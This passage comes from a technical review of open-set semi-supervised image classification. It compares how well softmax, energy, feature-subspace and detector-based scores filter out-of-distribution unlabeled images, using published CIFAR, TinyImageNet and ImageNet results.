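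But MixUp can't be the whole explanation either, because MixMatch blends images in the same way and had an error of 22.08% at full mismatch. The mask probably also helps by reducing the unlabeled loss. If a rejected image counts as zero, then $\gamma = 0.85$ removes most of that loss, whichever images it rejects. The network would keep the benefit of the blended labeled images and avoid most of the harm from training on vehicles.

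The same effect could account for part of the gain at 75% mismatch. Nair and colleagues don't report a run that rejected 60% of each batch at random, which would show how much of the 5.7-point gain comes from the ranking and how much from a weaker unlabeled loss.

### UASD

Chen and colleagues tested UASD on three harder tasks, with 100 labels per class. On CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, half of the unlabeled classes were unknown. In the third task, the labeled images came from all 100 CIFAR-100 classes and the unlabeled ones from the 200 TinyImageNet classes, 86.5% of which were unknown. The table gives the median error (%) over the last 20 epochs, averaged over five runs.

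| Method | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | CIFAR-100 with TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 39.79 | 61.64 | 48.31 |
| Pseudo-labeling | 43.30 | 62.41 | 53.30 |
| Mean Teacher | 40.98 | 60.54 | 49.67 |
| Weight averaging (SWA) | 37.66 | 57.97 | 44.61 |
| UASD | 35.93 | 57.15 | 42.83 |

UASD beat the baseline by 3.9 to 5.5 points. SWA, which has no filter, achieved 55% of that gain on CIFAR-100, 82% on TinyImageNet and 68% on the combined task. UASD beat SWA by 1.7 points on CIFAR-100, 0.8 on TinyImageNet and 1.8 on the combined task, and the TinyImageNet difference is about as large as the variation between runs.

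Even this remainder is not all due to the filter, since UASD also trains toward soft targets averaged over time. Chen and colleagues separated the two components in the six-animal test and plotted the results as curves. When they accepted every unlabeled image but kept the soft targets, the error rose consistently but stayed in what they call a reasonable range. When they kept the filter but used one-class targets, the error rose a lot. Removing both gave the worst results.

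Filtering by softmax score improves the final classifier, but soft targets seem to matter more. Filtering helps more without soft targets, which makes sense because an unknown-class image that passes the filter, such as a truck, does more harm when its target is a single class.

### Conflicting measurements of UASD

Later studies were less favorable. Saito and colleagues left UASD out of their comparison because its published errors on CIFAR-10 with 400 labels per class were above 20%, while their own network had an error of 20.0% when trained on the labeled images alone.

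This comparison mixes two sets of training conditions. With 400 labels for each of the six animals and the same type of network, the supervised baseline's error was 24.0% in Chen and colleagues' paper, 23.8% in Han and colleagues', 22.5% in *AuxMix* (Banitalebi-Dehkordi, Gujjar and Zhang), and 20.3% in Nair and colleagues'. When Han and colleagues applied FixMatch's strong image distortions to the labeled images, their baseline's error fell to 16.3%.

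The baselines therefore span almost eight points, although they all use the same labels and no unlabeled images. UASD's gain is much smaller. At 50% mismatch, Huang, Sidhom and colleagues cite 78.2% accuracy from the original paper, about 2 points above that paper's baseline. The objection by Saito and colleagues shows that better training on the labels alone can achieve as much as UASD did, but it doesn't show that the filter failed under its original conditions.

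*AuxMix* has a similar problem, because its UASD error at full mismatch probably comes from Chen and colleagues. Its errors for four of the five older methods match theirs after rounding. The UASD error is 22.47%, the same as the supervised baseline listed in *AuxMix*, so the filter appears to have no effect. Against the baseline in Chen and colleagues' study, it would be a gain of about 1.5 points.

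Huang and colleagues ran UASD with labeled CIFAR-100 images and unlabeled ImageNet images, half of which were OOD. UASD reached 44.90% accuracy, compared with 45.31% for the supervised baseline. The difference is smaller than the variation between runs, so UASD does not appear to have improved accuracy. However, they averaged only 10 past predictions for each image, and averaging so few led to higher error in the original UASD ablation.

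Han and colleagues made the most informative comparison, testing UASD and plain pseudo-labeling under the same conditions. Plain pseudo-labeling already has a fixed softmax threshold, but UASD filters more strictly and also uses soft targets. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the labels-only baseline in the second column. Half of the classes in each dataset were unknown, and the mismatch proportion is the share of unlabeled images that are OOD.

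| Dataset | Labels only | Method | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 58.68 | Pseudo-labeling | 61.68 | 60.20 | 60.12 | 57.79 | 57.62 |
| | | UASD | 60.30 | 59.42 | 59.92 | 58.94 | 58.74 |
| TinyImageNet | 39.66 | Pseudo-labeling | 43.42 | 42.88 | 41.94 | 39.72 | 38.94 |
| | | UASD | 43.34 | 42.34 | 41.80 | 41.08 | 36.16 |
| ImageNet-100 | 48.12 | Pseudo-labeling | 50.04 | 49.32 | 48.36 | 47.40 | 46.96 |
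| | | UASD | 50.24 | 48.68 | 48.12 | 48.00 | 47.04 |

At 25% and 50% mismatch, UASD was slightly worse than plain pseudo-labeling on all three datasets. At 75%, it was better on all three, by 0.6 to 1.4 points. A strict filter seems to help when most of the unlabeled images are OOD and to hurt slightly when most are useful. But even at 75%, UASD beat the baseline by only 0.3 and 1.4 points on the first two datasets, and it was just below the baseline on ImageNet-100.

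### Reusing rejected images

TOOR filters unlabeled images by softmax score and then reuses some of the rejected ones. Huang and colleagues tested it without the reuse on CIFAR-100 with ImageNet, and it reached 45.34% accuracy, about the same as the supervised baseline of 45.31%. The Π-Model, which TOOR uses for its unlabeled loss, reached 43.81% without any filter. The filter therefore seems to have prevented most of the accuracy loss from the unlabeled images, but it did not improve on the supervised baseline. Adding the reuse raised accuracy to 49.15%.

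TOOR reuses images through adversarial feature alignment. A second network, the discriminator, receives the features $h(x)$ of an image and estimates the probability $D(h(x))$ that the image belongs to the accepted group. If $A$ contains the labeled and accepted images and $R$ the rejected ones, the discriminator learns by reducing

$$L_D = -\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{x \in R} w(x)\,\ln\big(1 - D(h(x))\big) - \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{x \in A} \ln D(h(x))$$

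(The published formula swaps the two groups, which contradicts the paper's definition of $D$.) The layers that compute the features are trained to increase this loss, which pushes the features of rejected images toward being indistinguishable from those of accepted ones. A gradient reversal layer between the two networks flips the sign of the gradient, so both can learn in the same training step.

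Treating all rejected images this way would pull trucks toward cats and dogs. The weight $w(x)$ is meant to prevent that. It combines two measures:

1. Domain similarity, $w_d$, is the discriminator's estimate for the image divided by the average estimate for all unlabeled images.
2. Class tendency, $w_c$, is the gap between the image's two largest averaged softmax probabilities, divided by the average gap.

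The measure that varies more among the rejected images gets more influence:

$$w = \frac{\text{var}(w_d)\, w_d + \text{var}(w_c)\, w_c}{\text{var}(w_d) + \text{var}(w_c)}$$

Suppose an airplane has a domain similarity of 1.6 and a class tendency of 1.5, because the network scores "bird" clearly above the other classes. For a truck, the values are 0.4 and 0.1. If class tendency has three times the variance of domain similarity, the airplane gets a weight of about 1.5 and the truck about 0.2. Training then moves the airplane's features toward those of the known-class images. Once its softmax score is high enough, the airplane passes the filter and is included in the ordinary unlabeled loss.

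TOOR thus deliberately makes some OOD images more likely to pass its filter. Huang and colleagues argue that such images still carry information because they resemble one known class and not the others. In their plots, many images of the digit 9 ended up among the zeros, and some airplanes among the birds. The next table shows how reusing these images affected accuracy, in percent, when half of the unlabeled images were OOD.

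| Dataset | No reuse | All rejected images weighted equally | Domain similarity only | Class tendency only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 89.08 | 86.40 | 89.52 | 90.87 | 91.69 |
| CIFAR-10 | 75.74 | 71.82 | 76.37 | 77.22 | 78.25 |
| CIFAR-100 with ImageNet | 45.34 | 43.16 | 46.79 | 48.20 | 49.15 |

Reusing every rejected image equally lowered accuracy by 2 to 4 points, so the choice of images matters. Class tendency, which comes from the softmax output, helped more than domain similarity. The quality of the scores also matters. With reuse but without averaging or temperature, accuracy on the third dataset was only 45.28%. Neither reuse alone nor averaging and temperature alone beat the baseline on that dataset, but combining them added almost four points.

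It is less certain that the gain comes from OOD images. The rejected group also includes ID images that the filter wrongly discarded, and the ablation doesn't separate the two. On the third dataset, the labeled images come from CIFAR-100 and the unlabeled ones from ImageNet, so even the ID images look different from the labeled ones. Huang and colleagues attribute the poor results of most other methods to this difference. Aligning the features may have helped mainly by making those ID images usable.

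### Harmful, harmless or useful?

UASD rests on the view that OOD images do harm and should go. TOOR treats some of them as useful, and He and colleagues argued that they need not do damage at all. Han and colleagues tested the question directly, in experiments where all the unlabeled images were OOD and the experimenters knew their true classes. They compared four ways of using them:

1. Omit them and train on the labeled images alone.
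2. Assign each unknown class to a different known class, for example all ships to "bird". Han and colleagues tried ten random assignments and kept the best result.
3. Put all of them in one extra class.
4. Give each unknown class its own extra class, using the true labels.

At test time, the network could choose only among the known classes. The values are accuracies in percent.

| Use of the OOD images | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
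|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted | 76.21 | 88.33 | 58.68 | 48.12 |
| Assigned to known classes | 75.99 | 84.40 | 50.52 | 45.60 |
| One extra class | 77.95 | 88.31 | 58.76 | 49.56 |
| True classes | 79.25 | 92.07 | 63.90 | 55.96 |

The same images lowered accuracy by up to 8 points, made little difference or raised it by up to 8 points, depending on the targets used in training. This resolves much of the dispute, because an image of a truck can lower accuracy when the loss trains the network to label it a horse and raise accuracy when the loss trains the network to recognize trucks. Han and colleagues suggest that learning to tell airplanes from trucks trains the network to detect wings, which then helps it tell birds from dogs.

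The true classes are unavailable in practice, so the full method estimates them by clustering. It applies the re-balanced filter to confident images and sorts low-scoring ones into a few extra classes of equal size. On CIFAR-10 at 100% mismatch, the filter alone reached 75.4%, below the baseline of 76.2%. Adding one extra class raised accuracy to 77.3%, and adding four raised it to 78.5%. With four extra classes but ordinary pseudo-labeling instead of the re-balanced filter, accuracy was only 74.2%. As in TOOR, the filter was necessary for the gain but didn't produce it alone.

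Clustering captures only part of the possible benefit, and sometimes none. On ImageNet-100 at full mismatch, the method reached 47.6%, slightly below the baseline, while true labels would have given 56.0%.

Stronger image distortions also reduce how much a filter can help. When Han and colleagues used them for every method, including the baseline, their full method beat plain pseudo-labeling by only 0.3 points at 50% mismatch, down from 1.9 without them. At full mismatch it still led by 2.7 points, but mostly because plain pseudo-labeling fell below the baseline. The full method was only 0.6 points above the baseline.

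*AuxMix* also trains on the images it rejects, but its target for them is equal probability on every known class. It first pretrains the network on all the images to predict how far each has been rotated, then accepts unlabeled images whose features resemble those of a labeled class. When all the unlabeled images were vehicles, Banitalebi-Dehkordi and colleagues measured an accuracy of 85.9%, compared with 77.5% for training on the labeled images alone.

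Little of that gain comes from selection. Accuracy was still 84.6% without selection and 85.1% without the equal-probability target. Most of the improvement probably comes from the rotation pretraining, which trains on vehicle images without giving them animal labels, but no run omits the pretraining. The results are also somewhat optimistic, because Banitalebi-Dehkordi and colleagues report the best test score and the best threshold.

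Another of their experiments suggests that OOD images can help even when their content is irrelevant. With 4,000 labeled CIFAR-10 images and 50,000 unlabeled images of pure random noise, pseudo-labeling raised accuracy from 59.9% to 64.9% and FixMatch raised it to 65.9%. Noise contains no information about animals or vehicles, so the most likely explanation is that a large network was overfitting the few labeled images and that any additional task reduced the overfitting. Some of the gains that other studies attribute to useful OOD images could have the same cause.

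### The case against filtering

Huang, Sidhom and colleagues argue that even a perfect filter would be a poor solution. When they removed every vehicle from the unlabeled set in the six-animal test, MixMatch classified the animals worse than it did with the vehicles included, at every level of mismatch. They also report that several SSL methods did worse after perfect filtering than with the group's own procedure, which uses all the images.

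Fix-A-Step changes an existing SSL method in two ways. It first blends labeled images with other labeled or unlabeled ones, as MixMatch does. Then, for each batch, it compares the gradient of the labeled loss, $g_s$, with that of the unlabeled loss, $g_u$, and updates the weights $\theta$ by

$$\theta \leftarrow \begin{cases} \theta - \epsilon\,(g_s + \lambda g_u) & \text{if } g_s \cdot g_u > 0 \\ \theta - \epsilon\, g_s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

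where $\epsilon$ is the step size and $\lambda$ the weight of the unlabeled loss. To a first approximation, the upper update changes the labeled loss by $-\epsilon\,(\|g_s\|^2 + \lambda\, g_s \cdot g_u)$, which is negative whenever the condition holds. A small enough step therefore always reduces the labeled loss on the current batch, though not necessarily on other images.

The rule is less precise than gradient rectification, which removes only the part of $g_u$ that opposes $g_s$. It also accepts or rejects whole batches, so it doesn't separate ID from OOD images. If the gradients of OOD images are mostly perpendicular to $g_s$, as *Geometric Gradient Rectification for Safe Open-Set Semi-Supervised Learning* found, a batch of OOD images will pass or fail largely by chance.

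In the ablation at 100% mismatch, most of the benefit comes from blending. The values are accuracies in percent, with 400 labels per class.

| Version | Π-Model | Mean Teacher | Virtual adversarial training | Pseudo-labeling | FixMatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 73.90 | 73.75 | 73.87 | 75.45 | 78.45 |
| Gradient rule only | 74.50 | 74.33 | 75.35 | 75.92 | 79.73 |
| Blending only | 77.25 | 78.38 | 77.87 | 77.88 | 81.53 |
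| Both | 79.18 | 79.23 | 78.52 | 78.72 | 82.73 |

Fix-A-Step adds blending and the gradient rule, while the methods given perfectly filtered images use their standard training, so the gap between them reflects more than the choice of images. A fairer test would also run Fix-A-Step on the filtered set. The MixMatch experiment is the only one that changes just the images.

The six-animal test also puts perfect filtering at a disadvantage. The unlabeled images come from only four classes, so removing the vehicles leaves three animal classes at 25% mismatch, two at 50% and one at 75%. At 75%, an SSL method trains on about 4,100 unlabeled images of one animal, such as horses, and none of the other five. Correct pseudo-labels would nearly all be "horse", which could bias the classifier toward that class. Huang, Sidhom and colleagues list this kind of imbalance among their possible explanations,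 along with unsuitable hyperparameters and the effect of unlabeled images on batch normalization, which rescales features using averages over each batch.

Filtering can reduce error far more when every known class appears in the unlabeled set. Saito and colleagues used unlabeled images of all six animals and all four vehicles. With 400 labels per class, the error was 20.0% when training on the labeled images alone, 16.3% with FixMatch and 5.9% with OpenMatch. With the same number of labels, Huang, Sidhom and colleagues measured an error of about 18% for OpenMatch at 50% mismatch, where only two of the six animals appear among the unlabeled images. The missing classes probably explain much of the difference.

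OpenMatch's success isn't direct evidence that softmax filters work, because OpenMatch uses a different score and extra losses that change the features. FixMatch filters with a softmax threshold and has no separate detector. On ImageNet-30, where Saito and colleagues found the unknown classes easier to detect, FixMatch reduced the error from 20.9% to 12.9%. OpenMatch reduced it to 10.4%, so FixMatch achieved about three quarters of the improvement.

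Both kinds of test are more orderly than a real image collection, so Huang, Sidhom and colleagues also used 353,500 unsorted heart ultrasound images from a hospital in Boston. The classifier had to recognize four standard views, but routine scans contain at least nine, and the labeled set had a much higher share of patients with a valve disease than the unlabeled set. Fix-A-Step improved all three SSL methods they tried and did better than OpenMatch. The improvements over standard training also held on images from hospitals in Britain and France, although accuracy there varied more with the choice of training patients.

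## Do other scores separate the groups better?

When the softmax score ranks vehicles above animals, no threshold can make the filter work, so the obvious fix is a different score. Some alternatives reach AUROCs above 95% in settings where softmax is close to chance. But most methods that introduce a new score also change how the network trains on the unlabeled images, and either change can improve the ranking. Isolating the effect of the score requires comparing several scores on the same network.

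### What softmax discards

Logits of (2, 0, 0) and (12, 10, 10) both give a softmax score of 0.787, because the gaps are the same. Yet every logit in the second set is 10 higher, which may mean that the image contains much more of what the network associates with known classes. The energy score keeps this information:

$$E(x) = -\ln \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}$$

The energies are −2.24 and −12.24. A lower energy suggests a known class, so the second image looks safer.

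To compare the two scores, let $z_m$ be the largest logit and let $r$ measure how close the others come to it:

$$r(x) = \ln\Big(1 + \sum_{j \neq m} e^{-(z_m - z_j)}\Big), \qquad \ln s(x) = -r(x), \qquad -E(x) = z_m + r(x)$$

A strong second class lowers the softmax score but slightly improves the energy score, where lower values indicate a known class. Suppose the logits for "cat", "dog" and "horse" are (6, 6, 0) for an image of a cat and (2, 0, 0) for an image of a truck. The softmax scores are 0.50 for the cat and 0.79 for the truck, so softmax ranks the truck as more likely to be a known class. The energies are −6.69 and −2.24, so energy ranks the cat higher. Energy could reduce over-rejection because it doesn't penalize an image for resembling two known classes.

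It isn't clear in advance which sign $r$ should have. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) compares softmax, energy and the largest logit alone by the share of OOD images each accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of ID images. Softmax did best on the ResNet-50d network, energy on MobileNetV3 and the largest logit on Swin Transformer.

Energy also has a weakness, because it depends on the overall level of the logits, which the ordinary training loss doesn't directly control. For example, the loss is the same for logits of (2, 0, 0) and (12, 10, 10). If known classes end up with lower energy, that is again a side effect of training.

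Wallin, Svensson and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open-Set Semi-Supervised Learning with Self-Supervision*, add a loss that does control it. Their method, SeFOSS, first trains on the labeled images and, without using classes, on all the unlabeled ones. This self-supervised loss rewards the network for giving a weakly and a strongly altered copy of an image similar features. After 50,000 steps, SeFOSS computes the energies of all labeled images and takes their median $M$ and interquartile range $R$, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. It then sets two thresholds:

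$$\tau_{\text{ID}} = M - aR, \qquad \tau_{\text{OOD}} = M + bR$$

Images with energies below $\tau_{\text{ID}}$ get pseudo-labels. For images with energies above $\tau_{\text{OOD}}$, an additional loss pushes the energy up to a fixed margin. Images in between contribute only to the self-supervised loss, which applies to every image. When SeFOSS sets $\tau_{\text{ID}}$ with $a = 0.2$, fewer than half of the labeled images have energies below it, so the threshold is strict. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) also uses two energy thresholds to sort unlabeled images into three groups.

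Almost all of SeFOSS's advantage comes from how it trains the network rather than from the switch from softmax to energy. Wallin and colleagues used CIFAR-10 as the known classes, with 4,000 labels, and CIFAR-100 images as OOD. When they trained a network with only the labels and self-supervision, softmax gave an AUROC of 89% and energy gave 90%. Adding SeFOSS's pseudo-labels and energy loss raised this to 92%. A network trained only on the labeled images reached 74% with the energy score, and a FixMatch network reached 69%.

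### Scores based on features

The last layer reduces hundreds of features to one logit per class, and anything that doesn't affect a logit is lost. If a network has learned to recognize wheels, but that feature has no weight in any of the animal classes, the logits won't show that the image contains a truck.

ProSub uses the features directly. It averages the features of the labeled images in each class and considers the subspace that these averages span, meaning all the feature vectors one can build by scaling and adding them. If the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the same subspace, the score of an image with features $h$ is

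$$s_{\text{sub}}(x) = \frac{\|Q^{\top} h\|}{\|h\|}$$

This score is the cosine of the angle between the features and the subspace. Suppose there are three features and the averages for "cat" and "dog" lie along the first two axes. An image with features (3, 3, 1) scores 0.97, although its cosine similarity to either average is only 0.69. An image with features (1, 0, 3) scores 0.32. The score is high for an image that lies between two known classes and low for one whose features point mostly outside the subspace.

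The number of classes has to be well below the number of features. The CIFAR-100 tests used 512 features and a subspace of at most 100 dimensions. If the class averages spanned the whole feature space, every image would score 1.

Wallin and colleagues compared softmax confidence with logit-based scores. The semi-supervised network had trained on the labeled images and with self-supervision, but not yet with any loss that acts on the scores. In the CIFAR-100 test, it had 2,500 labels, and the OOD images came from CIFAR-10. In the ImageNet test, it had 5,000 labels, with 50 known and 50 unknown classes. The fully supervised networks had labels for every ID image but saw no OOD images during training. The table gives AUROC in percent.

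| Score | CIFAR-100, semi-supervised | CIFAR-100, fully supervised | ImageNet, semi-supervised | ImageNet, fully supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 63 | 79 | 77 | 77 |
| Energy | 65 | 81 | 80 | 79 |
| Largest logit | 65 | 81 | 80 | 79 |
| Subspace | 92 | 73 | 93 | 58 |

Each column describes a single network, so differences within a column come from the score alone. Energy is two or three points better than softmax on every network. The subspace score is 29 and 16 points better than softmax on the semi-supervised networks, but 6 and 19 points worse on the fully supervised ones.

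The reversal suggests that the subspace score depends on features that self-supervision has already shaped. Training a network only to tell known classes apart doesn't encourage it to represent unknown classes along separate directions in feature space. Self-supervision also uses images from the unknown classes, and in plots of the features, these classes began to form separate clusters.

ProSub then adds a loss that raises the scores of probable ID images and lowers those of probable OOD images. With 10,000 CIFAR-100 labels, the AUROC was 63% with neither this loss nor self-supervision, 87% with the loss alone, 96% with self-supervision alone and 98% with both.

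The rule for deciding which images count as ID also affects how well the scores separate the groups. ProSub normally decides at random, according to each image's estimated probability of being ID. When Wallin and colleagues used Otsu's threshold instead, the AUROC fell from 97% to 67% in a test with 2,500 labels. Early in training, the scores of the two groups still overlapped and the threshold was so low that many OOD images counted as ID, and further training reinforced those mistakes.

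### Contrastive features

Park and colleagues use their contrastive features in a method called OpenCoS. With $g(x)$ for an image's features and $v_k$ for the average of class $k$, the score that separated animals from vehicles with an AUROC of 98% is

$$s_{\text{con}}(x) = \max_k \frac{g(x) \cdot v_k}{\|g(x)\| \, \|v_k\|}$$

Park and colleagues report no softmax AUROC for the same encoder, but they gave the same pretraining to methods that filter by softmax confidence. The table shows percent accuracy on the six animal classes when 40% of the unlabeled images are vehicles.

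| Method, after contrastive pretraining | 4 labels per class | 25 labels per class |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, labels only | 65.6 | 80.0 |
| UASD (softmax filter) | 43.9 | 82.2 |
| RealMix (softmax filter) | 64.4 | 80.3 |
| OpenMatch (one-vs-all filter) | 52.1 | 86.1 |
| ReMixMatch, no OOD filter | 47.6 | 81.6 |
| ReMixMatch with OpenCoS | 81.3 | 87.2 |

With four labels per class, neither softmax filter did better than a linear classifier trained on the labels alone, even though the features were good. With 25 labels per class, OpenCoS was still 5 points ahead of UASD, but only one point ahead of OpenMatch.

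OpenCoS does more than filter, so the score can't claim the whole gain. In an ablation with CIFAR-10 as the known classes, four labels per class and house numbers as OOD images, filtering raised ReMixMatch's accuracy from 22.5% to 50.9%. The other components raised it to 58.0%. They include soft labels for the rejected images, which OpenCoS computes by applying softmax to the similarities:

$$q_k(x) = \frac{e^{\text{sim}_k(x)/0.1}}{\sum_j e^{\text{sim}_j(x)/0.1}}$$

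For an image of a gazelle, this softmax gave "deer" a probability of 78%. For a pizza, the five largest probabilities were all between 10% and 11%, close to the 10% each class would get if all ten were equally likely. So a softmax can give suitably low confidence for an unknown class when its inputs come from good features.

### Detectors that can reject every class

The one-vs-all detectors in OpenMatch supply the "none of these" option that softmax lacks. Let $d_k(x)$ be the probability, according to the detector for class $k$, that an image belongs to that class. For a labeled image of class $y$, the loss is

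$$L_{\text{ova}} = -\ln d_y(x) + \max_{k \neq y} \big[-\ln(1 - d_k(x))\big]$$

The first term raises the detector's output for the correct class. The second lowers the highest output among the other detectors, so an image labeled "dog" lowers the cat detector's output if that is the highest of the wrong ones. An unlabeled image passes if $d_{\hat{y}}(x)$, the output for its predicted class $\hat{y}$, is at least 0.5.

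The labeled images alone don't teach these detectors much about trucks. Saito and colleagues therefore add a soft consistency loss on all unlabeled images, which compares the detectors' outputs for two randomly cropped copies, $x_1$ and $x_2$:

$$L_{\text{oc}} = 2\sum_k \big(d_k(x_1) - d_k(x_2)\big)^2$$

If the horse detector scores two copies of a truck image 0.7 and 0.3, the loss pulls both scores toward the middle instead of pushing the truck into one class.

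To measure how much this loss contributes, Saito and colleagues ran an ablation with FixMatch switched off. They also tried applying the consistency loss to the ordinary classifier, roughly as UASD does. The table gives the detectors' AUROC in percent. The outer values in the first row are calculated from the differences the paper reports.

| Dataset, known / unknown classes | Labels per class | No consistency loss | On the classifier | On the detectors |
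|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 6 / 4 | 50 | 60.5 | 70.6 | 81.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 6 / 4 | 400 | 75.8 | 88.5 | 96.8 |
| CIFAR-100, 80 / 20 | 100 | 73.2 | – | 85.0 |
| ImageNet-30, 20 / 10 | 130 | 81.3 | – | 89.3 |

Without the consistency loss, the detectors did about as well as those trained on labels alone. Adding the loss improved their results by 8 to 21 points, with no change to the score used to separate the groups. Even with the ordinary classifier, the loss accounted for at least half of the improvement on CIFAR-10.

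### A score learned from the unlabeled images

To train MTCF's separate OOD score, $u(x)$, Yu and colleagues start from targets that they know to be partly wrong:

1. Every labeled image gets a target of 0 and every unlabeled image a target of 1.
2. The network learns to predict these targets $t$ with the loss $-t \ln u(x) - (1-t)\ln(1-u(x))$, averaged separately over the two sets.
3. From the tenth epoch on, the network's own prediction replaces the target of each unlabeled image. Labeled images keep a target of 0.

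An unlabeled dog has a target of 1, but it looks like the labeled dogs, whose target is 0, so the network might predict 0.6 for it. That prediction becomes its new target, and training on the labeled dogs can lower the next prediction further. A truck doesn't look like any of the labeled images, so its prediction stays near 1. The method uses a high learning rate because this makes networks less likely to memorize wrong targets.

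In the test where softmax had AUROCs of 51% and 54% with 250 CIFAR-10 labels, ODIN reached 55% and 58%, and MTCF reached 98.9% and 99.8%. This comparison favors MTCF, since only MTCF had trained on the OOD images. Those images also came from other datasets, so the network could have learned to recognize their source. But MTCF also worked when the CIFAR-10 animals were ID and the other CIFAR-10 classes were OOD. It accepted 98% of the animal images, and 94% of the images it accepted were ID.

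A fairer comparison is with UASD's softmax filter, which Yu and colleagues ran inside the same MixMatch training. With Tiny ImageNet photographs as OOD images, accuracy was 82.4% without a filter, 83.5% with UASD's and 86.4% with MTCF. With scenes as OOD images, it was 76.3%, 80.9% and 86.7%. MTCF's accepted images were only slightly purer than UASD's, at 98% to 99% ID, but MTCF kept over 99% of the ID images, while UASD kept about two thirds. Most of MTCF's advantage therefore probably comes from rejecting fewer ID images.

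Saito and colleagues compared MTCF with the full OpenMatch method. The values are AUROCs in percent, and the labels-only column again uses one-vs-all detectors.

| Dataset, known / unknown classes | Labels per class | Labels only | MTCF | OpenMatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 6 / 4 | 50 | 63.9 | 96.6 | 99.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 6 / 4 | 100 | 64.7 | 98.2 | 99.7 |
| CIFAR-10, 6 / 4 | 400 | 76.8 | 98.9 | 99.3 |
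| CIFAR-100, 55 / 45 | 50 | 76.6 | 81.2 | 87.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 55 / 45 | 100 | 79.9 | 80.7 | 86.5 |
| CIFAR-100, 80 / 20 | 50 | 70.3 | 79.4 | 86.2 |
| CIFAR-100, 80 / 20 | 100 | 73.9 | 73.2 | 86.8 |
| ImageNet-30, 20 / 10 | 130 | 80.3 | 93.8 | 96.4 |

OpenMatch and MTCF both separate the groups almost perfectly on the CIFAR-10 split. On CIFAR-100, OpenMatch clearly outperforms the labels-only detectors, while MTCF's results vary a lot between runs and show no real gain at 100 labels per class. Saito and colleagues attribute MTCF's weak classification results there to Otsu's threshold, which works poorly when the share of OOD images changes.

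### Telling "unknown" from "unsure"

IOMatch's extra class helps tell an unknown image from one that the network merely can't place among the known classes. With softmax probabilities $p_k$ and one-vs-all probabilities $d_k$, its targets are

$$q_k = p_k\, d_k, \qquad q_{\text{unknown}} = 1 - \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k\, d_k$$

Suppose a network gives "cat" and "dog" a softmax probability of 0.5 each, while the detector for each class gives 0.8. The probability of "unknown" is then only 0.2. If both detectors gave 0.1, it would be 0.9, although the softmax score would still be 0.5.

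Kong and colleagues, in *Diversify and Conquer*, measure disagreement instead. Their network has ten classification heads, which are final layers that share the same features. For an image, let $p^{(i)}$ be the list of class probabilities from head $i$. The score is the average over all pairs of heads of

$$\exp\big(-\|p^{(i)} - p^{(j)}\|_1\big)$$

where the double bars mean the sum of the absolute differences. If one head gives a truck (0.95, 0.05) and another gives it (0.05, 0.95), the sum is 1.8 and the score for this pair is 0.17, even though each head has a softmax score of 0.95. If both heads give a cat (0.5, 0.5), the score is 1. The second case shows that disagreement and uncertainty are different things, so a hard ID image can score well as long as the heads are unsure in the same way.

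Heads that share features tend to agree, so Kong and colleagues add a loss that makes their predictions on unlabeled images statistically independent. They apply this loss only to the heads because it would harm the shared features. A third loss then uses the resulting estimate of which images are unknown to train the shared features. The next table shows the results of adding these components to FixMatch one at a time. "Open" is average accuracy over the known classes plus one "unknown" class, and all values are percentages.

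| Components | CIFAR-100, known classes | CIFAR-100, open | ImageNet-30, known classes | ImageNet-30, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FixMatch | 59.8 | – | 72.7 | – |
| Ten heads | 60.4 | 41.5 | 74.1 | 50.1 |
| Heads that must differ | 61.3 | 54.9 | 75.3 | 62.8 |
| Also training the features | 64.2 | 61.8 | 82.3 | 67.9 |

Forcing the heads to differ improved detection of unknown classes by about 13 points on both datasets, but it improved the classifier by only about one point. Training the features improved the classifier by another 3 points on one dataset and 7 on the other. These experiments didn't test a softmax detector on the same network or report AUROCs, so they don't show how much better disagreement ranks the images than softmax would.

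If the known classes form a tree, another option is to sum the softmax probabilities over a branch. If husky, beagle and poodle each get 0.3, the softmax score is only 0.3, but the probability of "dog" is 0.9. *Semi-Supervised Hierarchical Open-Set Classification* found that confidence in a single general category did not indicate whether a prediction of that category was right, but confidence in a whole branch did, so it could be used to select pseudo-labels.

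### Better score or better training?

The table below compares complete methods, using results that Wallin and colleagues collected or measured. The CIFAR-10 experiments used 1,000 labels, with CIFAR-100 as the OOD data. The CIFAR-100 experiments used 2,500 labels, with CIFAR-10 as the OOD data. Tiny ImageNet was split into 100 known and 100 unknown classes, with 5,000 labels. Each cell gives AUROC and then accuracy on known classes, in percent. The first two rows use the energy score, and the other rows use each method's own score.

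| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 62 / 54.5 | 61 / 34.6 | 61 / 38.1 |
| FixMatch | 66 / 92.7 | 46 / 72.0 | 57 / 59.9 |
| MTCF | 81 / 83.0 | 82 / 40.5 | 59 / 39.6 |
| OpenMatch | 93 / 92.2 | 86 / 63.3 | 66 / 53.8 |
| IOMatch | 69 / 91.8 | 56 / 68.9 | 62 / 57.8 |
| SeFOSS | 90 / 91.5 | 79 / 68.5 | 61 / 59.2 |
| ProSub | 92 / 92.8 | 97 / 74.2 | 72 / 60.9 |

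FixMatch's row shows that the energy score can't make up for training a network on OOD images with wrong pseudo-labels. FixMatch's AUROC on CIFAR-100 was 46%, which is below chance, while SeFOSS reached 79% with the same score.

A better ranking also doesn't guarantee a better classifier. FixMatch had one of the worst rankings in every column, but only ProSub was more accurate. When Wallin and colleagues varied the share of OOD images, FixMatch's accuracy hardly fell as long as that share stayed below 40%, while its AUROC dropped quickly. They conclude that special methods for class mismatch matter mainly when the finished classifier must recognize unknown classes.

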